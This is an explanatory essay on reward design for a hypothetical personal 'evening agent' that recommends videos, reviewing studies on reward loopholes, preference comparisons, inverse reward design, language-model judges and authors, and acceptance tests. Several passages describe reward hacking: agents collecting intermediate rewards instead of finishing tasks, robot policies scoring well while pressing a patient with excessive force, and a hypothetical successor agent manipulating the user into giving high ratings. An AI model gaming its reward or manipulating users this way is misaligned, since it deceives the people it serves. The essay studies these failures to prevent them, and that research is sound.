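One participant, P25, reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. They gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Consider an agent that has just drunk and could now make a trip to the food:

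| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Eat | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Become thirsty, not yet hungry | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Whole trip | 16 | | 1.15 |

If the agent instead stands beside the water for those 16 steps, it earns 16 × 0.3 = 4.8. It therefore never eats.

This simplified calculation ignores discounting and the random thirst that also occurs beside the water. But if the agent were thirsty there on one step in ten, it would still earn about 2.7, more than twice what the trip earns. In their full calculation, Booth and colleagues also found that the best policy under P25's reward is to keep drinking indefinitely.

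The problem is the reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. That state is useful only because it lets the agent eat, but P25 rewarded it as if it were valuable in itself. If its reward were −0.3, the trip would total −1.85 and waiting would total −4.8, so the agent would go and eat. A simpler reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would also work, because the trip would total 6 and waiting would total 0.

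Knowing about this trap doesn't always help people avoid it. P23 explained aloud that it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, since the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 per step for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

Almost all the participants (97%) rewarded or punished intermediate states in this way, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) similarly reports that 10 of 11 participants in one study chose dense rewards, which give feedback throughout the task, over sparse ones. Intermediate rewards can speed up learning, but the agent can also learn to collect them instead of completing the task. A quick check is to add up the reward the agent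 would get if it repeated the easiest action, such as showing trailers, all evening.

### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

Experts usually find a reward by trial and error. They try some numbers, train an agent, look at the result and adjust. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward this way. The final numbers may overfit, meaning they work well with one algorithm but badly with others.

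To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They trained agents on all of their rewards using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the person had abandoned did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. P20, for example, discarded a reward that produced about 138,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 training games with the DDQN algorithm. P20's final reward produced about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

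Changing one training setting can change which rewards work best. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and for each one ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

A user may endorse a reward because they like how the agent behaves. If the operator later switches to a new learning algorithm, the agent may behave quite differently even though the weights on the settings page are the same. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the real problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. The user could then endorse the first version and let engineers adjust the second, as long as the engineers keep checking the agent against the first.

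### People without training

People with years of training made these mistakes on a toy problem with four numbers. There is little reason to expect an ordinary user to do better with a feed. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Knox and Stone in which people without expertise also judged an agent's immediate behavior when giving it feedback and largely ignored how rewards accumulate.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) offer some more encouraging evidence in *Goals vs. Rewards*. They showed 15 people, recruited online, videos of simulated robots doing simple jobs such as moving a suitcase. Participants then specified an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a table of rewards. Participants got 47% of the rewards right but only 18% of the goals. For the goals, many listed facts that were true only partway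 through the job, such as the robot holding the suitcase.

When Rani and colleagues repeated this with five people and clearer videos, participants got 67% of rewards and 73% of goals right. Writing rewards was harder than writing goals. In the main study, rewards took about two and a half minutes on average, compared with under a minute and a half for goals, and most people preferred goals.

Laypeople can evidently write a reward for a short task with a definite end. But Rani and colleagues note that their simulated robots could not get stuck in loops, whereas P25's gridworld agent fails by repeating one rewarding action forever. A feed is more like the gridworld than the robot tasks, because there is always another clip.

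### Learning the weights from comparisons

One remedy is to have the user compare whole evenings instead of giving numbers. Software then finds weights that explain the choices. This avoids the mistake of scoring moments, since the user already accounts for each evening's length when judging which was better.

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people usually choose the option with the higher total reward and make more mistakes when the totals are close. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two sessions, the probability that the user prefers A is

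P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose Session A has a value of 6 to the user and runs 10 minutes past bedtime, while Session B has a value of 8 and runs 40 minutes past bedtime. The software has to determine how much each late minute should count.

| Weight per late minute | Reward of A | Reward of B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 73% chance of preferring A |
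| −0.05 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 62% chance of preferring B |

If the user chooses A, the answer favours a weight of −0.1 over −0.05 by almost two to one, because −0.1 gave that choice a 73% chance and −0.05 gave it only 38%. The user might have answered carelessly, so the software collects many answers and looks for the weights that make the full set most probable.

The method can only find weights for features it has. If the user dislikes late sessions mainly because the sessions wake their partner, and no feature records whether the partner is home, the software will attribute all of the dislike to lateness. The agent will then be too strict on nights when the partner is away. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in the weight without correcting this error.

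### Finding the features and choosing the questions

The features of a reward function therefore need to be chosen as carefully as their weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process intended for people without expertise. The person first lists everything they want from the task. For each item, they ask why it matters, and keep asking until they reach something they want for its own sake. Someone planning a car journey might list avoiding traffic and construction work, then find that they want both in order to save time.

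The person then looks for a measurable proxy for each basic objective, such as trip length in seconds. If the agent could cheat on one measure, Shi and Knox suggest using several that the agent can do well on together only by doing roughly what the person wants. An algorithm then removes redundant measures. When some measures fully determine another, the reward can include whichever are easier to obtain.

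The last step finds the weights by asking "would you rather" questions. The software makes up the options, so it can design each question to narrow down a particular weight. Suppose the evening agent's reward gives 1 for each point of self-rating, and the weight on each late minute is somewhere between 0 and −0.2. The software asks whether the user would rather have an evening they would rate 6 that ends on time, or one they would rate 8 that runs 20 minutes late. The two options earn the same reward if the weight is −0.1. If the user prefers the first, the weight must be between −0.1 and −0.2. The next question might compare the same punctual evening with one rated 9 that runs 20 minutes late, which would tie at −0.15. Five answers narrow the range to a width of less than 0.01. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

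This is very efficient, but it relies on every answer being right. If the user misreads the first question, the software rules out the correct half of the range and no later answer can restore it. Bradley-Terry learning tolerates mistakes better but needs more answers. Asking about important trade-offs in more than one way, as the previous section suggested, would also catch some of these mistakes. Shi and Knox present the process and its mathematics and leave trials with an interface to future work.

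In experiments with real people, researchers typically ask very few questions. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people made six comparisons for each robot task, and participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) made ten. In both studies, the researchers had already fixed the correct reward for each task and conveyed it to participants through instructions or examples. This let them measure accuracy, but such studies can't show whether six or ten questions are enough for people who are still working out what they want.

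### Treating a written reward as evidence

Some users will still prefer to set the weights themselves. Inverse reward design lets them do so without the agent taking those weights literally. The method treats a written reward, together with the situations its author had in mind, as evidence of what the author wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption that people tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environment they are designing it for, so their choice is much weaker evidence of what they want in other environments.

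*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the standard example. Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her training map contains grass and dirt but no lava, so she never thinks to penalize lava. A robot that took her reward literally would walk through lava on a new map. The inverse method considers many possible true rewards and keeps those under which Rob's behaviour on the training map would have been good. Some of these penalize lava heavily and others do not, because the training map had no lava to rule either kind out. Rob then avoids anything that might be very bad under one of the remaining rewards, so he goes round the lava. In tests, this worked even when the reward had no feature for lava and Rob had to rely on raw observations.

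For the evening agent, the equivalent of lava might be live gambling streams that the operator adds to the catalogue in March, after the user set their weights in January. An agent that took the weights literally would treat the streams like any other video and might score them very highly on minutes watched. An agent using inverse reward design would treat the weights as no evidence about gambling and hold the streams back.

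An agent this cautious would be just as wary of a harmless new genre. Unlike Rob, a personal agent can easily avoid this problem by asking the user.

Situations the user already knows about call for a different approach. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that people write a separate reward for each environment, and that software treat all of them as evidence about one underlying reward. The user could set separate weights for a working night, a Saturday and a holiday, without finding numbers that suit all three. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse methods, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others.

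### Language models as judges

With a verbal reward model, such as the one Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment builds, nobody has to write a formula for the reward. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, simpler version. The user only describes what they want or gives a few examples, and the language model judges each of the agent's attempts against that description or those examples during training.

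Kwon and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 on three games in which they knew the correct reward. In one, two players negotiate over how to share books, hats and balls, and the user wants an agent that negotiates in a particular style, such as stubbornly. Given three examples with short explanations, the language model judged 90% of negotiations correctly, compared with 50% for a small model trained on the same three examples. The small model needed hundreds more examples to match that accuracy. In a simpler game about dividing money, one example was enough for the language model, but its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points when the researchers removed the explanation.

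They also ran a pilot with ten users, who picked a negotiating style or invented one such as "polite", and explained three examples of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, users rated agents trained for their style 3.72 on average, and agents trained for the opposite style 1.56. This shows that the agents had learned something about what each user meant. But the opposite style is an easy baseline to beat, and 3.72 is well below the maximum score.

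This approach appeals to users because they can endorse their own words instead of a table of weights. But the reward also depends on how the model interprets those words, and the user may never learn that it counts a cliffhanger as "absorbing".

### Language models as authors

A language model can also write the reward function as code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a short description of a task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each. The system then showed GPT-4 the most successful reward function, with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and asked for 16 more. After five rounds and several restarts, the resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

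Eureka also improved on the experts' rewards when it started from them, even when those rewards were poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. This fits the gridworld case, where nobody doubted that hunger and thirst were the right things to measure. It also suggests that users should say which quantities matter and software should work out how to combine them.

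However, Eureka needs a separate score for the finished behaviour to choose between candidates. The benchmark supplies this score for a robot task, but somebody would have to supply it for the evening agent. If the operator used time spent, Eureka would produce a reward function that was effective at keeping people watching. Ma and colleagues tried replacing the score with a person's written comments on a simulated humanoid that was learning to run. A large majority of 20 other people who watched videos of the result preferred it to the version trained for the benchmark score because its gait was safer and more stable, although it ran a little slower.

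A policy can score well without doing what people want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares several systems of this kind. In a simulated task in which a robot scratches a patient's itch, one policy scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. In walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed figures to hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. The misdesigned rewards here were part of the benchmark, and people had written them by hand.

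There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the difference between rocking in place and walking is obvious even with so small a sample. The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these systems improve, unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective. They also found that people agreed much more about whether the robot had completed a task than about whether it had done so naturally. A user's complaint about an evening will often be about how something was done.

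### EARS: comparing imagined outcomes

Most of these methods require training agents again and again to see what a reward produces. That is expensive, and with real users or patients it can be harmful. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, present a method, EARS, that settles on a reward before any agent has acted. It combines language models with learning from comparisons:

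1. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They follow a fixed series of prompts to list the objectives people might have, drop those that the available data can't measure, and write each remaining one as a short piece of code. These are the reward features.
2. The models estimate the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a whole trajectory.
3. The software invents trajectories by picking a random total for each feature within its range. An imagined trajectory is just this list of totals, with no sequence of events behind it.
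4. The software picks the pair of imagined trajectories whose ranking it is least sure of. It considers only pairs that differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.
5. A person, a formula or a language model chooses the better one. The software updates its estimates and returns to step 4.

The resulting reward function is a weighted sum of the features. For the evening agent, step 4 might compare 60 minutes of watching that ends on time with 90 minutes that ends 20 minutes late, all else equal.

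Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling self-driving cars on a busy road. For each domain, they treated two existing reward functions as the "true" objectives. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two reward functions rank the same trajectories. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

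The first test used the true reward function to answer the comparisons, with some random mistakes added. After 2,000 answers, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic objectives, 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin objectives, and 0.90 on the simpler traffic objective, average speed. It needed no more answers than methods that learn from real trajectories, and often fewer. When the software used the simulator's raw variables instead of features from the conversation, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07, because it wasted questions on variables unrelated to the objective.

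In the second test, Gemini 3 answered the comparisons after reading a description of the objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this with asking Gemini 3 to write the reward function directly from the same description. The table shows the results for their most detailed descriptions.

| Objective | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, loose and stable rules | 0.58 | 0.71 |
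| Pandemic: the same, and no tightening when infections are low | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and comfort | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

These descriptions were more precise than anything a user would write. Another language model wrote them from the code of the true reward, and they included exchange rates. In one, an extra 1% of the population in critical condition counted, in effect, as much as the strictest lockdown. Even so, a very detailed description often gave no better reward than no description. For the health-risk objective, the model scored 0.16 when it knew only the task and 0.21 with the full description. Descriptions did help with simpler objectives, such as average speed.

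The same model did much better on the insulin objectives when it compared outcomes than when it wrote a formula. Like people, it seems to be able to tell which of two outcomes fits a description but to struggle to choose numbers that will produce the right total over thousands of steps. EARS doesn't always work, since neither approach succeeded on the traffic objective that combined speed, safety and comfort. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

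No human stakeholders took part in this work. Language models held the conversation about features, and a formula or a language model answered every comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still an open question whether people can reason sensibly about imagined trajectories, some of which could never happen. For example, an imagined evening might include six finished films but only 30 minutes of watching.

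The number of comparisons is a more basic obstacle. Making 2,000 comparisons at ten seconds each would take a user more than five and a half hours. A language model could answer for them based on a description of their aims, but the user would have endorsed only the description, not the model's thousands of judgements. To check those judgements, the operator could have the user answer 20 of the same questions. If the user and the model disagree on six, either the description left out something the user cares about or the model misread it, and the operator could start by examining those six answers.

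## Letting the user inspect what the reward will produce

Users can check 20 of a language model's answers, as the previous section suggested, to find out whether the model understood their description. But this check doesn't show them what an agent trained on those answers will do in a particular situation, and they can't endorse a list of weights without foreseeing its effects.

Weights are easy to misread because their size depends on the units. A reward function might give 0.02 for each minute watched, 1 for each point of self-rating and −0.1 for each minute past bedtime. A user who saw these weights on a settings page would probably conclude that the rating matters most and watching time least. If the page used hours instead of minutes, the weights would be 1.2 for watching, 1 for the rating and −6 for lateness, and the rating would look least important, though the reward function would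 be the same.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, finds that agreement between a person and an agent about a reward includes both agreement on the features and their weights and agreement on the behaviour that follows from them. A person who knows the weights may still not know what behaviour they will produce, as the mistakes of the experts in Booth and colleagues' gridworld study showed.

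### Ways to show a reward function

An operator can put the weights into words, preferably as trade-offs such as "finishing ten minutes late cancels out one rating point", which hold whatever units the weights use. An operator can also describe the agent's behaviour in words. In an experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people saw part of an agent's behaviour and predicted its next action, then predicted again after reading an explanation. The language model's explanations made them significantly more accurate, with no significant difference from explanations by human experts. However, they predicted only one action at a time, which is much easier than predicting what an agent will do over a month of evenings.

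Users can also watch sample trajectories. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, Huang, Held and colleagues look for the behaviours that best illustrate a robot's reward, assuming that people draw only rough conclusions from examples. They stress that the examples need to cover a wide range. Five typical weekday evenings would therefore be a poor selection.

Users can see a reward function's trade-offs more easily by comparing two outcomes. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions With Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows part of a trajectory beside an altered version, with the reward for each. Suppose the user watches two 40-minute episodes, finishes on time and rates the evening 7, for a reward of 8.6. If they watched a third episode, finished five minutes late and gave the same rating, the reward would be 8.9. The user now knows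 that the agent will keep them up slightly late for an episode that doesn't make the evening any better.

A contrastive explanation can also compare two agents, such as the current one and a proposed replacement. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) points out that this avoids repetition but requires the reader to keep the reference agent in mind. This comparison probably suits a user who already knows the current agent well.

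Some cases are worth showing to the user because they could expose a flaw in the reward function. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian who is walking two dogs. If the car slows down, it might be reacting to the person or only to the dogs. The agent therefore explains its reward, and a tester accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the agent offers alternatives and the tester picks the one closest to the right reasoning. Similarly, if the evening agent's user has only ever watched comedy in short clips, their good evenings can't reveal whether the reward function rewards comedy or brevity. Showing the user how it scores a two-hour comedy would make that clear.

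An agent could also name the feature it seems to be missing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) sets up an experiment comparing this with letting people watch the robot act on its flawed reward. The explanations there always name the right feature, but an agent that misdiagnosed its own flaw could point its user to the wrong one.

The operator should test whether any explanation it gives has worked, since people can feel that they understand an agent when they don't. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asks people to pick a game-playing agent's real goal from four descriptions, so a guess has a 25% chance of being right. With one type of explanation, people could recognise an agent that was trying to lose a life just from whether its future rewards were positive or negative. They needed more attention and some knowledge of the reward functions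 to tell the other three goals apart. An operator could show its users four objectives, including "keep you watching as long as possible", and ask which one the evening agent has.

### What people understand, and at what cost

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT have run several experiments on explaining reward functions to people. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compares many types of explanation across reward functions of different sizes. As the number of features grew, people understood less and reported a higher mental workload. Telling them the reward directly worked at every size, but giving them all or nearly all of the information was also associated with a higher workload.

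Abstraction, which groups related features, was the best of the other approaches. With the most complex rewards, it was associated with a lower workload and people rated it more highly. For the evening agent, an abstraction might group minutes past bedtime, late autoplay and cliffhangers after ten o'clock as "keeping me up".

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, examined how much detail an abstraction should keep. They measured understanding with two tests. In the feature ranking test, people put the features in order of importance, and the researchers compare each pair with the true order:

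FR = (pairs in both rankings) / (pairs in either ranking)

Suppose the true order is rating, lateness, watching, and the user answers rating, watching, lateness. Both rankings put rating above the other two, but they order lateness and watching differently. They share two of the four distinct ordered pairs, so FR is 0.5.

In the best demonstration test, people try to earn as much as they can under the reward they have just learned about:

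BD = 1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return)

If the best possible evening earns 8.6, the worst earns −1.4 and the one the user plans earns 6.6, BD is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental workload.

Sanneman and colleagues asked 51 people to plan routes across a five-by-five grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1, and analysed the answers of 45 of them. Participants saw a coloured map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions, instead of the 25 individual rewards. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards. Others grouped them by row or column, which could be just as detailed but told people less about the rewards. The researchers call this loss of information "distortion" and measure it as the average squared error of the best possible guess at a square's reward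 from its region. If a region contains two squares with rewards of 0.2 and 0.6, the best guess is 0.4 and the distortion is 0.04.

On a grid with random rewards, distortion correlated negatively with feature ranking (−0.83) and best demonstration (−0.68), and workload rose with the amount of detail (0.53). On a grid where rewards changed smoothly from square to square, distortion again correlated with poorer understanding on both measures (−0.97 and −0.63), but the correlation between detail and workload was weak (0.23) and not statistically significant. In a second experiment, people read a map of colours and then applied it to a separate grid of coloured samples. Distortion still correlated with worse feature ranking, but its correlation with worse demonstrations was not significant.

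Extra detail therefore takes effort, and it helps only if the groups accurately reflect the reward. An operator could show the evening agent's user three or four groups and let them open any group to see more. But the operator could also abuse the grouping by putting minutes watched under "enjoyment", which would make the explanation simple and easy to remember but misleading.

### Searching for the highest-scoring behaviour

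A loophole may not appear in any explanation or ordinary sample. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an early method, ReQueST, for finding loopholes before an agent acts. The software first learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions, which allows it to invent trajectories. It then invents four kinds:

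| Invented behaviour | Purpose | Example for the evening agent |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model is least certain about it | Settle an open question | An absorbing film that is also upsetting |
| It has the highest predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that scores well | A ten-hour session on a Saturday |
| It has the lowest predicted reward | Check that the model recognises harm | Gambling streams at three in the morning |
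| It is least like anything labelled so far | Cover unfamiliar cases | An evening of nothing but music |

The user labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels, and how much the networks disagree measures the uncertainty. The software then invents new trajectories for the user to label. This cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent starts acting on the learned reward only after that.

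Searching for whatever maximizes predicted reward exposes loopholes, because a trained agent also seeks whatever scores highest, even if the high score is a mistake. The search shows the user what the agent would aim for while they can still reject it. If the reward function underrates something good, the agent will probably avoid it, which is a loss but usually less dangerous than a loophole.

The Saturday session is an example. Under the weights of 0.02, 1 and −0.1, Session S scores 8.6. A session from 12:30 to a bedtime of 22:30 earns 12 for its 600 minutes, so it scores 13 even if the user rates the day 1 out of 10. A user who had looked only at weekday evenings would not have seen that a long session can score higher despite such a low rating.

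Reddy and colleagues describe a similar case in a navigation task, where the agent has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first examples showed only the way to the goal from the lower left. The reward model wrongly extrapolated that moving past the goal, up and to the right, was also good, so the first reward-maximizing suggestions were in the upper right corner. Labelling them neutral fixed the error before any agent acted on it. The final model recognised every unsafe state in the test, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately put the trap where those methods would rarely encounter it.

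It is unclear how much the reward-maximizing suggestions contributed. Removing only them from the navigation task did no harm, while removing only the suggestions about uncertain cases did. The users were simulated by a program that gave correct labels. A later study, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), used feedback from people and reports roughly a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically requires.

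For the evening agent, learning how the environment responds means learning how the user responds. An invented evening is only as believable as the software's prediction of how the user would rate it. The search may also produce evenings that make no sense. Reddy and colleagues' method can restrict the search to realistic trajectories. This worked best in a car-racing game, but in the navigation task the software had to consider unrealistic trajectories to find the trap.

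### Comparing two rankings

Once the user has some evenings to compare, they can rank them and check their ranking against the reward function's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which expresses this comparison as a number. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it to test EARS. The table adds two evenings to Sessions S and L and scores all four with the weights 0.02, 1 and −0.1.

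| Session | Minutes watched | Self-rating | Minutes late | Return | Reward's order | User's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 30 | 8 | 0 | 8.6 | 1 | 1 |
| N | 120 | 6 | 0 | 8.4 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 60 | 7 | 10 | 7.2 | 3 | 2 |
| L | 90 | 4 | 45 | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |

Four evenings make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on M and N, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Opposite rankings would score −1. The full formula, a standard rank correlation called Kendall's tau-b, also allows for ties:

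(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward function, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Calculating the coefficient doesn't require knowing the "true" reward function, and multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the result. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that engineers can add potential-based shaping, a common type of training hint, without affecting the coefficient, as long as the trajectories being compared start from the same range of situations. These hints change every expected return by the same amount, so the order stays the same. If the user has endorsed a simple reward and engineers then adapt it to help an algorithm learn, the coefficient can help them check that the ranking hasn't changed.

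The coefficient counts all disagreements equally, however serious they are. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an average return of 4, so the reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The coefficient is 0.67 here too, although risking a crash is much worse than misjudging two pleasant evenings. The user should therefore see the disagreements as well as the coefficient.

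### Tests with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning, using the hunger-and-thirst gridworld that Booth and colleagues had used. Participants saw 12 trajectories in an order that supposedly came from an expert but was actually based on the task's own measure of success. For each pair of reward functions, they then had to choose the one that better matched this order.

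When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. Their reported workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart added. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

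*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, from January 2026, tested a harder task. Eleven practitioners with advanced degrees set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, trying to match the preferences of one of the researchers. The researcher had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant saw 15 of those pairs. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to both clips in a pair, but only six also saw the coefficient.

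Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and the results within them varied widely. People who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload but still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Agents trained on the lander's built-in reward function succeeded every time, so even the better group's rewards had serious flaws.

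In both studies, practitioners worked to satisfy someone else's fixed preferences. The evening agent's user would have to make the ranking as well as use it, and might change their mind halfway through. The 2025 comparison also leaves out the time needed to make the ranking.

### An acceptance test

The coefficient could still form the basis of a test that the user carries out before the evening agent starts work:

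1. The operator picks 12 evenings that the user hasn't seen and that played no part in setting the weights. They should differ widely and include some that the search for high scores produced.
2. The user ranks them from best to worst and marks any that would be unacceptable, before seeing the reward function's order.
3. The software calculates the coefficient and lists the pairs on which the rankings disagree.
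4. The user looks at each disagreement and decides whether the reward function is wrong or their own ranking was careless.
5. The user or operator revises whichever was wrong, then repeats the test with new evenings.

A user can realistically rank 12 trajectories. In the gridworld, coefficients from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, although a person's evenings may vary more than a small grid does. The user ranks them before seeing the agent's order, which could influence theirs. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) warns that people may assume an updated agent has improved. A user who assumes this would be quick to blame their own ranking whenever it disagreed with the agent's.

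Inspecting a disagreement can show which weight to change. In the table, the extra hour in Session N earns 1.2, which outweighs the one-point difference in rating. The weight on watching has to fall. Changing the penalty for lateness can't fix the order, because M is the later evening and would still lose to N with no penalty. With 0.005 for each minute watched and −0.05 for each late minute, the returns are 8.15 for S, 6.8 for M, 6.6 for N and 2.2 for L, which matches the user's order. The return for the ten-hour Saturday also drops from 13 to 4. Many other weights would produce the same order for these four evenings, so the new weights need testing on evenings that weren't used to choose them.

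The operator also has to decide what counts as a pass. Twelve evenings make 66 pairs, and agreement on 60 of them gives a coefficient of (60 − 6)/66 = 0.82. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how consistent the user is. If they rank the same evenings again the next day and their two rankings have a coefficient of only 0.8, requiring 0.95 for the reward function makes little sense. The reward function should fail if it ranks an unacceptable evening near the top, whatever the coefficient.

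### What a pass cannot show

A reward function can match the user on all 12 evenings and still go wrong in other situations. Muslimani and colleagues warn that trajectories from a narrow range of situations may hide misalignment in others. If all the test evenings come from ordinary working weeks, a pass is weak evidence of how the function will perform during a week in bed with flu, when bedtime doesn't matter and the user will watch whatever comes on.

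A more capable agent can also find behaviour that nobody ranked. Suppose the first version of the evening agent can only choose among popular films, and the user approves of what it does. Its successor, trained on the same reward function, might learn to show a heartwarming clip just before it asks for a rating. The earlier test result would still be accurate, but only for the evenings the first version planned. The operator should therefore repeat the search for high-scoring behaviour and the acceptance test before installing a stronger agent.

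The test also depends on the table's entries being trustworthy. If the user ranks evenings from a summary that includes "self-rating: 8", they can't tell whether the agent earned the 8 or manipulated them into giving it. Watching parts of the evenings would help but take more time. The ranking also reflects only the user's view, so the reward function could get a perfect score even if the agent keeps the user's partner awake.

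## Running a user's stated aims beside behavioural data

A reward function that passes the acceptance test still doesn't determine which film the evening agent should show tonight. The user may have decided how much an hour of sleep is worth and asked for something absorbing that ends by half past ten, but thousands of films fit that description. The agent has to predict which of them the user would rate highly, and the best evidence is usually the user's viewing history. Operators therefore combine users' stated aims with data on their behaviour.

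### What behaviour adds and what it distorts

*CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that people put only a small part of their preferences into words, so a recommender has to infer the rest from behaviour. These inferences are often right. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Meta uses to turn people's activity on Instagram and Facebook into a plain-language list of interests. In total, 393 users rated 7,261 of the interests on their lists and judged about 88.5% to be accurate.

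Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without being interested in them, and another 29% were interests that had passed. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. Even likes can be misleading. Meta reported in 2022 that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less.

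Behavioural data also reflects impulse. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2024), model a person as two decision-makers. One looks ahead and decides whether opening the app is worthwhile. The other is impulsive and takes the next item whenever it is tempting enough. A long session could mean that the items were good or that they were hard to resist, and the operator can't tell which from the time spent.

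A simplified version of this idea shows how large the error can be. Suppose that after each clip, the user is drawn into another with probability p, whether or not they think it is worth watching. The average session then lasts 1/(1 − p) clips. If the operator chooses slightly more tempting clips and p rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session doubles from 5 clips to 10, although the user might value none of the extra clips. In the full model, a person who expects to get stuck like this may stop opening the app.

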